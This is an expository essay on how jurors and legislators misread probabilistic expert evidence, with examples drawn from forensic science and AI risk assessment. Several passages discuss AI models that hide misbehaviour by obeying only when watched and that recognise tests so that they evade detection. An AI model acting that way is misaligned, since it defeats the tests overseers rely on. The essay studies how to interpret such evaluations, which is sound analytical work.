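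These experiments may also exaggerate the importance of a single phrase. Agnes Bali and Kristy Martire gave participants an entire expert report instead of an extract, and found no significant difference between numbers, verbal terms and flat statements that two samples matched. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, takes this as a reason to prefer likelihood ratios, since they seem no harder to understand. That inference goes a little far, because readers who ignored the conclusion and judged the report by its length or the expert's qualifications would also have shown no difference.

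### "Consistent with" and "reasonable scientific certainty"

Courts hear many phrases that aren't part of any probability scale. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the reports and testimony of the forensic experts in one Australian criminal case. All but one used vague expressions such as "consistent with", "similar" or "cannot be excluded". Only one, a biologist, gave a number, reporting that the DNA profile was about 760 million times more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. The biologist also wrote that a sample "could originate from" someone.

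"Consistent with" means only that the evidence does not rule the hypothesis out. An expert could truthfully say that the log pattern in the deleted records is consistent with deletion by an AI agent. But the expert could say the same if the pattern were just as common in deletions by people, which would make it worthless as evidence. The listener cannot tell from the phrase whether the likelihood ratio is 6 or 1. *Digital evidence exceptionalism?* quotes the complaint that such phrases give forensic scientists "a fairly easy life", because they require no real interpretation. In 2009 the US National Research Council found that forensic disciplines had not agreed on what "match", "consistent with" and several similar terms mean, in a passage quoted in *Probabilistic reporting in criminal cases in the United States*.

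Jurors often take forensic experts' terms to mean more than the experts intend. Dawn McQuiston-Surrett and Michael Saks tested the official vocabulary of American bite-mark analysts in 2008. The analysts' professional body intended "reasonable scientific certainty" as its strongest term, and "match" and "consistent with" as much weaker ones. Lay participants found "match" the most incriminating, and found "consistent with" more incriminating than "reasonable scientific certainty", presumably because the profession had given everyday words its own meanings.

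Another problem with "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty" is that it is a lawyers' phrase that scientists don't use. Experts repeat it because courts have come to expect it. Two interviewees in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, a study of people who work in American criminal justice, said that such statements have no clear meaning for lay fact-finders and suggest more certainty than an examiner can achieve. In 2016 the US Department of Justice told its own forensic experts to stop using the phrase. A lawyer may still press an AI researcher to use it when testifying in court.

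In *Certainty and Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*, Kadane and Koehler (2018) found that people gave a fingerprint more weight when the examiner claimed to believe or know that the defendant had left it than when the examiner drew a weaker, more defensible conclusion. But once the examiner had named the defendant as the source, more emphatic wording made no difference.

### Numbers for standards of proof

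Jurors must then compare their opinion with a standard of proof, which is also expressed in words. In 1978 the federal judge Jack Weinstein asked colleagues in a New York court to put percentages on the standards. For "beyond a reasonable doubt", the test in criminal trials, the answers ran from 76% to 95%. Judges agree more on the usual civil standard, the "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers explain as more likely than not, or over 50%.

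When Rita Simon and Linda Mahan surveyed judges, jurors and students in 1971, the jurors put the civil standard of proof at roughly 75%, only slightly below their figure for the criminal standard. This misreading could decide a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A juror who thinks there is a 60% chance that the system caused the loss should accept that point for the plaintiff, because the civil standard requires only more than 50%. But a juror who believes the law requires 75% will reject it, even after understanding the expert's estimate correctly.

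Stating a standard of proof as a number can help jurors apply it as the law intends. In experiments published in 1985, Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton gave some mock jurors the usual legal definitions of three standards of proof and others the figures 51%, 71% and 91%. Participants given the figures were less willing to find for the plaintiff when the standard was higher, but the legal definitions had no such effect. Judges have nevertheless generally refused to give juries a percentage.

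### Likelihood and confidence

Assessors also use words to describe how good their evidence is. The IPCC has a separate scale for this, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, based on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. American intelligence agencies tell analysts not to put a level of confidence and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. In January 2025 the CIA judged "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the covid-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. A hurried reader could take this to mean that the agency thought such an origin improbable.

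Something similar can happen with the word "low" in AI companies' own assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from its AI systems being misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the systems were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

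A senator who asked both organisations "Is the risk low?" would hear "yes" twice and might conclude that an outside body had confirmed the company's case. To illustrate with invented numbers, it is as if both gave a best guess of 2%, but one was almost certain the true figure lay between 1% and 3% while the other could not exclude 20%. A legislator who would act at 5% could relax after hearing the first but not the second. METR's assessment relies on the systems lacking certain abilities, so it also expires when a more capable system arrives, whereas trustworthy safeguards might carry over.

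Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had drawn the same distinction more sharply in the spring, about the danger of AI systems automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low", but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured by other evidence, including its own tests. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, but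 thought it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz included both parts of METR's October verdict in one heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026): "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

Words like "low" are also too coarse to show a trend. Early in 2026, Anthropic described the overall risk in one assessment as "Very low but not negligible", and in a later one as "Very low, but higher" than for earlier models. By August, the rating for misalignment had moved from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader of the ratings alone could not tell whether the risk had doubled or gone up twentyfold over those months.

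Chains of verbal claims are harder still to check. One heading in the August report calls it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's systems have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. The headings of the four supporting arguments are more modest: two say "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, purely for illustration, that each argument alone would bring a person who started at 50% down to 15% ("unlikely") or 30% ("somewhat unlikely"). If the four are independent, Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying the odds:

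(15/85)² × (30/70)² ≈ 0.0057, or a probability of about 0.6%.

If all four rely on the same tests and those tests share a flaw, together they may do little more than the best one alone, which leaves about 15%. "Very unlikely" describes the first result well but the second badly, while the wording of the four headings fits both.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend giving a probability together with a rating of the knowledge behind it: strong, moderate or weak. Even a careful team may have little data, so a weak rating does not mean that the assessors did poor work. They also suggest giving ranges, such as a 25–50% chance that a system produces false information, and comparing them with familiar events. The chance of two heads in two coin tosses is 25%, and the chance of heads in one toss is 50%. When Wilson and colleagues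 reviewed studies of fairness in hiring software, they found that researchers had left out any estimate of variability 75% of the time.

### Safety reports and statutes

The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, also relies mostly on words. The first edition, of January 2025, said that some experts thought it implausible that humans would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others saw a "modest-likelihood" risk. This conveys the disagreement, but a minister could not tell whether "modest" meant 1% or 20%. The 2026 edition reports that some developers added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Like the forensic expert's "cannot be excluded", "could not rule out" tells a lay reader only that the probability is above zero, though many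 will read it as an accusation and others as an all-clear.

Statutes often use words rather than numbers because a legislature cannot foresee every case and leaves some judgement to regulators and courts. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Lay readers may take "foreseeable" to mean "probable". Lawyers use it for harm that a sensible person could have anticipated, so a plane crash is foreseeable on every flight, though very unlikely. "Material" excludes trivial risks but sets no threshold for what counts as trivial.

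The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what it would cost to avoid, so even a low probability can qualify, although the phrase sounds like a high one. American courts often compare that cost with the expected loss, a test that the judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. A 0.1% chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 million. Under Hand's test, a company that skipped a $200,000 precaution against it acted unreasonably, while one whose only possible precaution cost $50 million may not have. An expert who tells a court that the chance is 0.1% has therefore not said whether the risk is unreasonable, and should not let a lawyer present the estimate as an answer to that question.

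### The case for words, and the reply

The best argument for words is that they do not suggest precision an estimate lacks, which is close to Gold's objection to "made-up" figures. Words may also be easier for the audience to understand. According to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, the Association of Forensic Science Providers proposed verbal explanations for that reason, though Martire warned that translating findings into words creates its own problems.

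The main problem with these words is that people can agree on one without noticing that they disagree about the probability. Kent's colleagues had all signed the same sentence, though their estimates differed by up to 60 percentage points. A committee of AI experts that agrees on "a serious risk" may be making the same mistake, and the legislators who receive its report will think the experts have reached a consensus. A range such as 5–20% avoids false precision just as well as a word does, and a committee member who privately believes the probability is 60% will object to it.

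There is also some evidence that expressing probabilities in words loses information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics to the few levels that verbal scales allow. The forecasts became less accurate, and those of the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. However, those questions mostly resolved within months, and the forecasters could learn from their scores. Nobody forecasting human extinction has had that kind of practice, so the difference between 10% and 12% may mean nothing in those forecasts. The difference between 1% and 20% might still be meaningful, and the word "low" can cover both.

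## Reading a probability backwards

Listeners can misinterpret even an exact probability for a well-defined event by reading it backwards. Nearly all US senators are over 40, but hardly anyone over 40 is a senator. People don't confuse these two statements because they know roughly how few senators there are. They lack such background knowledge about DNA profiles or AI safety tests. Many who hear "an innocent person would match 1% of the time" conclude that a person who matches has a 1% chance of being innocent.

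### Two errors about one match

Suppose someone leaves blood at a crime scene in a city of 500,000 adults. Its profile occurs in 1 person in 1,000, and a suspect has that profile. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the culprit lives in the city and that the laboratory makes no mistakes.

A prosecutor might argue that an innocent person has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, that the suspect matches, and that the chance of innocence is therefore 1 in 1,000. This is the prosecutor's fallacy. About 500 innocent adults in the city share the profile, along with the person who left the blood. If the police have no other evidence against the suspect, the chance that the blood is the suspect's is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%, rather than the 99.9% the prosecutor's argument implies.

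The defence commits the defence attorney's fallacy if it replies that the match is worthless because 501 people match. The test narrowed the possible sources from 500,000 people to 501, and most of the other 500 were probably nowhere near the scene. The match multiplies the odds that the suspect is the source by 1,000. If the other evidence had already put the probability at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the match raises it to 99.6%, or odds of 250 to 1. The same match can therefore leave the probability at 0.2% or 99.6%, depending on the other evidence, which both lawyers have left out.

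*Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) named the errors after lawyers who had made them. An experienced deputy district attorney insisted to one of the researchers that a match on a blood type found in 10% of people meant a 90% chance of guilt. If the chance of guilt was 20% before the match, the correct figure is 71%.

The error also turns up in court records. *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) quotes testimony from a Texas case about "a one in 5 billion chance that anybody else" could have committed the crime. Judges can make the mistake too. The paper also quotes an Arkansas opinion in which the court treated the frequency of a profile as the probability of "someone else leaving" the trace.

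Likelihood ratios do not remove the problem. An expert may say that the evidence is 1,000 times more likely if the suspect is the source than if someone else is, and a juror may hear that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely than not to be the source. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) describes this as mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds. A juror who makes this mistake has unknowingly assumed that, before the expert testified, there was a 50% chance that the suspect was the source.

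The same confusion can arise without any match. Croucher and Ward's *Statistical theatre* discusses the trial of Sally Clark, an English woman convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. A medical expert had told the jury that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like Clark's was 1 in 73 million. The figure was wrong because it treated the two deaths as independent, but even a correct figure would not have been the chance that Clark was innocent. Mothers who murder two babies are also extremely rare, and the jury needed to compare the probabilities of the two explanations. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results.

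### How often people make each error

Thompson and Schumann gave 144 undergraduates a written case about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. A hair in the mask matched the suspect's. Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if the suspect were innocent. The others read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million. They counted students as committing the prosecutor's fallacy if their final estimate of guilt was exactly 98%, and the defence attorney's fallacy if their estimate was the same before and after the hair evidence.

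With the first wording, 22% of students gave the prosecutor's answer, compared with 4% with the second. The defence attorney's fallacy was more common with the second wording (17%, compared with 8% with the first), though that difference could more easily be chance. This way of counting is crude. It missed any student who reasoned backwards but then took off a few points for doubts about the hair expert, and it attributed the defence's fallacy to any student who ignored the hair comparison because they thought the method was unreliable.

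In a second experiment, 73 students read two arguments, each based on one of the fallacies. A detective thought there was a 10% chance that a neighbour had committed a murder, and then learned that the neighbour had the killer's blood type, which 1% of people share. The detective's estimate should have risen to 92%. Of the students, 68% called the defence's argument correct, 29% called the prosecution's correct, and only 22% rejected both. Two-thirds of the students said at least once that the detective should not change the estimate.

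Thompson and Newman instead asked their 541 online participants directly whether certain statements were correct interpretations of the expert's testimony. Two statements reversed the probability, for example by putting the chance that the DNA came from anyone else at only one in a million. Psychologists call this the source probability error. It becomes the full prosecutor's fallacy when the listener also assumes that whoever left the trace is guilty. Another statement was that the evidence had little value because many other people could have left the trace.

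Of the participants, 64% accepted at least one of the two backward statements, and 49% accepted the defence's. They nevertheless rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. The verdicts differed greatly between groups:

| Errors accepted | Share of participants | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Source probability error only | 35% | 32% |
| Defence attorney's fallacy only | 18% | 3% |
| Both | 28% | 5% |
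| Neither | 12% | 15% |

The errors may not have caused the verdicts. A participant who believed the defendant's alibi would vote not guilty anyway, and might then agree with a statement that plays down the evidence. Some of the 28% who accepted both errors were probably agreeing with whatever sounded plausible. Someone who thinks there is one chance in a million that the DNA came from another person can hardly also think that many others could have left it.

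Other results support that suspicion. Of the participants whose expert gave a likelihood ratio, 91% accepted the backward statement that most resembled it, compared with 57% of those who read a random match probability. When the expert used only words, such as "very strong support", 26% accepted either backward statement. This doesn't show that words prevent the error, because the statements contained numbers that these participants had never seen.

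Reading a probability backwards is most dangerous when the evidence is moderately strong and the claim was improbable to begin with. Before the forensic evidence, the typical participant who answered on a scale of chances put the probability of guilt at about 1 in 1,000. If we ignore laboratory error and planted evidence, a likelihood ratio of one million raises that to 99.9%. A juror who reads the ratio backwards gets 99.9999%, which makes no practical difference. With a ratio of 100, the correct answer is about 9%, but the backward reading gives 99%.

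### Jurors who deliberated

In *Statistics in the Jury Box*, Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007) came much closer to a real trial. They recruited 480 people who had answered a jury summons in Delaware, showed them a 70-minute film of a robbery trial, and had them deliberate in juries of eight. In the film, two hairs from the robber's sweatshirt matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and it identifies individuals less precisely than ordinary DNA. An FBI analyst testified that the test excluded 99.98% of white men, but conceded that this left about six in the area. The defence's expert also counted near matches and put the number at about 57.

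In this study, errors that favoured the defence were more common. After deliberating, 40% of the jurors agreed that the DNA evidence was entirely worthless because other people could have left the hairs. The prosecutor's fallacy was harder to measure. Nearly half agreed that the evidence showed "about a 1% chance" that someone else had committed the crime, but a juror could properly reach that figure by combining the match with other evidence. Of the jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99% of the population, 55% agreed with the 1% statement, compared with 39% of those who did not. Kaye and colleagues used this difference of 16 percentage points as a very rough estimate of how many had reasoned backwards.

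The film favoured the defence attorney's fallacy, because the defence lawyer argued it aloud while the prosecution avoided the prosecutor's fallacy, as judges have told real prosecutors to do. The questionnaire may also have exaggerated the defence's advantage, because jurors seldom called the match worthless during deliberations. One juror correctly answered the defence's argument by pointing out that the 57 men were not all six feet tall and 170 pounds with a scarred face.

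Estimates of the backward error range from 3% of answers in Thompson and Schumann's second experiment to 64% of people in Thompson and Newman's. They vary with the wording, the arguments people hear and how researchers count, so nobody can give a single rate for jurors, let alone legislators. When people heard both sides' arguments, the defence's seemed more persuasive. If that holds for AI, a company that says "plenty of harmless systems fail this test" may persuade a committee more easily than a critic who claims to be 95% certain that the system is dangerous.

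Explaining what a likelihood ratio means may not stop jurors from reading it backwards. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025), participants watched a video of an expert's testimony that either included or omitted an explanation. Slightly more people gave the evidence exactly its stated weight after hearing the explanation. But it did not reduce the share whose answers were consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy, and the researchers did not consider the results convincing evidence of better understanding. A different explanation might work better, but an AI researcher who explains a likelihood ratio to a jury should not assume that the jurors will interpret it correctly.

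### An AI model that fails a test

Suppose 2% of AI models hide misbehaviour, for instance by following their instructions only when someone is watching. This share is called the base rate. A test flags 90% of the models that hide misbehaviour and 5% of those that do not. A legislator hears that the test has flagged a particular model and wants to know how likely that model is to be hiding misbehaviour.

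Two wrong answers come easily. One is 90%, which is the chance that a hiding model fails and not the chance that a failing model hides. The other is 95%, which comes from subtracting the 5% rate of false alarms from 100%, just as the deputy district attorney did with blood types. The correct answer is about 27%, as counts for 1,000 models show:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides misbehaviour | 18 | 2 | 20 |
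| Does not | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 flagged models, 18 are hiding misbehaviour, or about 27%. Most of the flags are false alarms because models that aren't hiding misbehaviour outnumber those that are by 49 to 1, even though the test flags only 5% of them. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5, or 18, and multiplying the prior odds of 20 to 980 by 18 gives odds of 360 to 980, which is a probability of about 27%.

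Physicians have trouble with the same calculation. *Communicating Statistical Information* (Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues, 2000) reports that 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School were asked to estimate the chance that someone with a positive test result had a disease. The disease affected 1 person in 1,000, and the test had a false-positive rate of 5%. The most common estimate was 95%, which 27 people gave. Only 11 gave the correct answer of 2%.

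A company's lawyer could make the opposite mistake and tell the committee that a flag means nothing, since 49 of the 67 flagged models are harmless. But the flag has raised the probability that the model is deceptive from 2% to 27%. That is too low to conclude that it is deceptive, but may be high enough to justify a closer inspection before release.

Passing the test also changes the probability that a model is hiding misbehaviour. Two of the 933 models that passed are hiding it, or about 0.2%, a tenth of the base rate. Now suppose the test catches only 30% of hiding models, perhaps because they recognise when they are being tested, as Kokotajlo warned the senators. Then 14 hiding models pass along with the 931 others, so the probability after a pass is 14 ÷ 945, or about 1.5%, only slightly below the original 2%. The false alarm rate is still 5%, so a company that advertises only this rate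 has told the legislator almost nothing about how reassuring a pass is.

People may find a pass harder to interpret than a failure. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, found some evidence that clinicians estimate probabilities less accurately after a negative test result than after a positive one, although few of the studies had looked at negative results. Clinicians tended to overestimate the probability in both cases. A legislator who did the same after a pass would worry too much about the model, while one who took "passed" to mean "safe" would worry too little.

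### Natural frequencies

The counts in the table of 1,000 models are natural frequencies. They come from splitting one group according to the base rate and then splitting each part according to the test results, without converting anything back to a percentage. "Ninety out of 100 hiding models and 5 out of 100 others" also uses frequencies, but they aren't natural ones. They describe two groups of equal size, which obscures how much more common harmless models are. Natural frequencies already include the base rate, so the listener only has to compare 18 with 18 + 49.

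Hoffrage and colleagues tested natural frequencies in Germany on 127 advanced law students and 27 legal professionals who would soon qualify as judges. The participants read two rape cases in which the defendant's DNA matched and there was little other reason for suspicion. The expert reported that 1 person in a million had the profile and that laboratories wrongly declared a match in about 0.3% of tests. When the figures were given as probabilities, 13% of the professionals and under 1% of the students correctly worked out the chance that the defendant was the source. When they were given as natural frequencies, 68% of the professionals and 44% of the students did.

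Presenting the evidence as counts also reduced guilty verdicts, from 45% to 32% among the professionals and from 55% to 33% among the students. Better understanding probably explains some of the drop, but counts also remind people of the others who would match, as in Koehler's experiments. A prosecutor could fairly complain that the format isn't neutral. The gain in correct answers is harder to dismiss, though more than half of the students still got the answer wrong.

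Research in medicine has found the same advantage. When Hoffrage and a colleague gave 24 physicians figures for a bowel cancer test as probabilities, 1 correctly worked out what a positive result meant. Of 24 others who received natural frequencies, 16 did. The systematic review of health professionals also found that natural frequencies improved estimates and made the calculation faster. None of these participants had training in the method. The experiments did not test judgments about AI, but the arithmetic is identical, so there is little reason to expect the advantage to disappear when the table describes models instead of patients.

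### When nobody knows the base rate

Someone has to supply the base rate for such a table. In medicine it comes from surveys of how common a disease is, but in a criminal trial it depends on all the other evidence, which the jury judges. *Lay Reactions to Quantitative Statements about the Weight of Forensic Science Evidence*, a set of slides by Thompson, points out that an expert cannot give the probability that two items share a source without taking a position on the strength of the non-scientific evidence. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* likewise places both the prior and the posterior odds outside the expert's field, leaving the expert only the likelihood ratio.

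For hidden misbehaviour in AI, the difficulty is worse. No survey can count the models that hide it successfully, and a regulator may be looking at ten advanced models rather than 1,000. The 2% in the example is invented, and any real figure would be somebody's judgement. Yet the answer depends heavily on it:

| Models that hide misbehaviour | Chance after a flag | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
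| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

The last row gives the same 95% as the backward reading, so reading the probability backwards amounts to assuming that half of all models are deceptive before anyone tests them.

An expert who presents only the 2% row mixes a personal opinion into what looks like a test result. Giving only the likelihood ratio of 18 avoids this, but many listeners will take it to mean that the model is 18 times more likely to be deceptive than not. Presenting several rows seems the better compromise. A legislator who thinks deception is rare can use the second row and a more worried colleague the third, and both can see that they disagree about the base rate, not the test. Several rows are harder to follow than a single table of counts, however, and the German experiment did not test this format.

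The base rate is better known for some kinds of AI monitoring. A company that scans millions of conversations for attempted fraud can have staff check a random sample and estimate how common such attempts are. Natural frequencies suit that kind of evidence well. When misbehaviour is rarer and better hidden, saying "imagine 1,000 models, and suppose that 20 of them are deceptive" at least makes it clear that the base rate is an assumption.

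Natural frequencies also become awkward when a model takes several tests. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese call them the gold standard for a single result but suggest they may be less suitable for tests in sequence. If the 67 flagged models took a second, independent test with the same error rates, it would flag 16.2 hiding models and 2.45 others, and fractions of a model are hard to picture. With odds, the reader multiplies by 18 again and gets about 6.6 to 1, or an 87% chance. If the two tests share a flaw, the chance may stay close to 27%.

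## Too little weight for strong evidence, the wrong direction for weak evidence

A juror can read a likelihood ratio the right way round and still give it far too little weight. In the experiments that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, the average effective ratio was weaker than the presented one, with one possible exception, and usually much weaker. A presented ratio of one million often produced a median effective ratio below 10. That ratio should move someone from a probability of 1% to 99.99%, but an effective ratio of 9 moves them only to about 8%.

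Participants discounted weaker evidence less. When experts presented a ratio of 25, the median effective ratios in one experiment were between 4.5 and 9. In another, a ratio of 100 produced medians below 10. Nance and Morris (2005), in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, tested members of an Illinois jury pool with a ratio of at least 4,000, and Morrison and colleagues put the median at 7. The typical participant moved by a similar amount almost regardless of the ratio presented. But individuals varied widely, with effective ratios from 0.01 to 10,000 in the experiment by Thompson and Newman.

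No format was consistently best. Random match probabilities, likelihood ratios and verbal phrases all received too little weight. Nance and Morris found that some ways of presenting and explaining a match probability reduced the shortfall. But a chart that converted prior probabilities into the correct posterior ones did not change the median, which stayed at 7. Thompson and colleagues explained likelihood ratios on video, which also helped little. One experiment may be an exception. Participants who saw the number beside a full verbal scale gave answers of about the right size, but Morrison and colleagues could not work out how the experiment's researchers had calculated the effective ratios.

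### A step instead of a slope

Most experiments nevertheless found that participants gave stronger evidence more weight. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may sort ratios into just two groups, weak and strong, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. Most researchers compared only two ratios, one on each side of that boundary, so they would have found a difference even if people ignored every other change in the number. Three experiments are more informative:

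| Ratios presented | Result |
|---|---|
| 4.5, 450 and 495,000 | 450 had more effect than 4.5, but 495,000 had no more than 450 |
| 5, 55, 550, 5,500 and 550,000 | 5 and 55 had about the same effect; the other three had a larger effect, again about the same for each |
| 5,500 and 5.5 million | No difference detected |

The 0-to-100 answer scale in the experiment with five ratios may help explain why participants reacted similarly to the highest ones. Someone who began at 50% and followed Bayes' rule perfectly would reach 99.8% with a ratio of 550 and 99.9998% with one of 550,000, and might well write "100" both times. The scale explains the similar reactions to 5 and 55 less well, because those ratios should lead from 50% to 83% and 98%, and participants could easily have given either answer. In the experiment with 4.5, 450 and 495,000, participants answered in odds, which have no upper limit,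 and still treated the two higher ratios alike.

Other results don't fit well with the idea of a single step. Koehler's participants in 1996 reacted alike to 100 and 1,000, although the step should fall between them. When Thompson, Grady and others asked people in 2018 to choose the stronger of two statements, most correctly chose 1 in 10 million over 1 in 100,000, but 18% thought 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence. The step is still only a hypothesis, and to test it, Morrison and colleagues recommend presenting at least two ratios on each side of the supposed boundary.

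### When weak support backfires

Weak evidence can move people in the wrong direction. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, gave 494 people a summary of a larceny trial with incriminating shoeprint evidence. The expert described the strength of that evidence either as a ratio (4.5, 450 or 495,000) or in the matching words ("weak or limited", "moderately strong" or "very strong" support).

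Participants who read "4.5" became slightly more convinced of the defendant's guilt, as they should. Those who read "weak or limited" became less convinced, and NASW reports that more than half of participants made this error. In a second experiment, with 411 people, the expert's evidence sometimes favoured the defendant. Weak evidence of guilt again made participants less convinced of guilt, but weak evidence of innocence did not make them less convinced of innocence.

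In 2014 Martire and other colleagues compared four ways of presenting weak evidence of guilt:

| Format | Participants who moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Mark on an unnumbered line | 38% |
| Phrase with the full verbal scale and its numbers | 32% |
| Likelihood ratio as a number | 13% |

Showing the whole scale halved the error, presumably because readers could see that even the lowest phrase stood for a ratio above 1. The 13% for numbers may be partly noise. No expert in Thompson and Newman's experiment called the evidence weak, yet 6% to 8% of participants thought guilt was less likely after hearing about an incriminating match, and some of them were probably not paying attention.

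The reaction can also be sensible. If a prosecutor has had a year to build a case and offers only a faint shoeprint, a juror may infer that nothing better exists. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) tested this explanation with a game. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, average more than 5 inches. A contestant can see all five sticks and may reveal one to the judge. The contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the average is more than 5 inches.

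Suppose the contestant reveals a 6-inch stick. On its own, the stick is weak evidence that the average is long. But if the contestant chose the longest stick, the other four are each at most 6 inches. If each is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 6, their expected average is 3.5, and the expected average of all five is 4. The judge should therefore think a long average less likely than before seeing the stick.

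Of the 723 participants, 485 had said beforehand that they expected contestants to show their strongest stick first. When these participants saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's claim fell to 35 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the other 238, the average stayed at 50. Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

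This reasoning is sound for the prosecution's case as a whole, but it doesn't apply to the shoeprint itself. An examiner who compares one print with one shoe and reports a ratio of 4.5 hasn't picked that result from a collection. The explanation does fit the finding that only incriminating evidence backfired. The prosecution has to prove its case, so jurors may expect it to present its best evidence, and may expect less from the defence.

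Suspicion of a persuader is probably not the only cause. *Perceiving Speaker’s Certainty* describes experiments on public policy in which people who received weak evidence that a policy would succeed thought success less likely than people who received no evidence did. They had judged the same evidence supportive when they considered it by itself. Perhaps thinking about one weak reason for success kept them from thinking of better ones. Some jurors may also take "weak support for guilt" to mean "guilt is unlikely".

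### Why DNA outweighs a shoeprint

People also judge a number by the field it comes from. In Thompson and Newman's study, the expert used the same numbers and phrases for DNA as for shoeprints, but 24% of participants convicted on the DNA and only 10% on the shoeprint. Some participants estimated guilt on a scale where each step multiplied the odds by about ten. On average, DNA moved them up two steps and a shoeprint moved them up one, so the DNA raised their odds of guilt about 100 times and the shoeprint about 10 times.

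Participants seem to have adjusted the expert's figures to fit what they already believed about how good each kind of evidence can be. When the expert said that 1 person in 100 would match the DNA by coincidence, participants put the chance at just under 1 in 1,000 on average. For shoeprints, they thought a coincidental match was more likely than the expert had said.

A belief like this can limit how much weight people give to evidence. Among participants who answered in odds, a shoeprint with a likelihood ratio of 100 had an average effective ratio of 4.4, and one with a ratio of one million had 1.3. That difference may be chance, but making the ratio 10,000 times larger clearly did not increase the weight participants gave the evidence. Some may have found the larger figure too good to be true. Participants did give the stronger evidence more weight when the expert stated the shoeprint's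 strength as a random match probability, with an average effective ratio of 1.7 for 1 in 100 and 11 for 1 in a million. Thompson and Newman suspect that an estimate of how many shoes would match sounds more scientific than a statement that the evidence is "one million times more likely".

Jurors who discount experts' phrases for strong evidence may also end up closer to the truth than jurors who accept them, because those phrases can overstate the evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports likelihood ratios for facial comparisons that are modest compared with what the phrases on published scales suggest. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* raises the same concern about firearms.

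### How much of this is irrational?

Jurors give strong evidence low weight partly because they have sensible doubts about its reliability. Suppose a juror accepts that only one innocent person in a million would match by coincidence, but thinks a laboratory error or planted evidence would produce a false match in one case in 1,000. For this juror the evidence has a likelihood ratio of just under 1,000, and treating it as one million would be a mistake.

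Thompson and Newman tested whether such doubts could fully explain the results. They asked participants how likely an innocent person was to be the victim of a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up, and calculated how much weight each participant's answers justified. On the scale with tenfold steps, participants gave DNA roughly the justified weight but gave shoeprints about 30 times less than was justified. These doubts can therefore explain the reaction to DNA but not to shoeprints.

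Thompson and Newman propose that people also consider how credible a type of evidence seems. DNA may seem more credible than shoeprints because television dramas treat it as proof of identity, while shoes are mass-produced. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the results and had not measured credibility.

Some people may avoid extreme conclusions. In the 2025 video experiment, participants who already thought a match was likely tended to give the expert's ratio less weight. Such caution violates Bayes' rule, but it is understandable in someone who fears convicting an innocent person.

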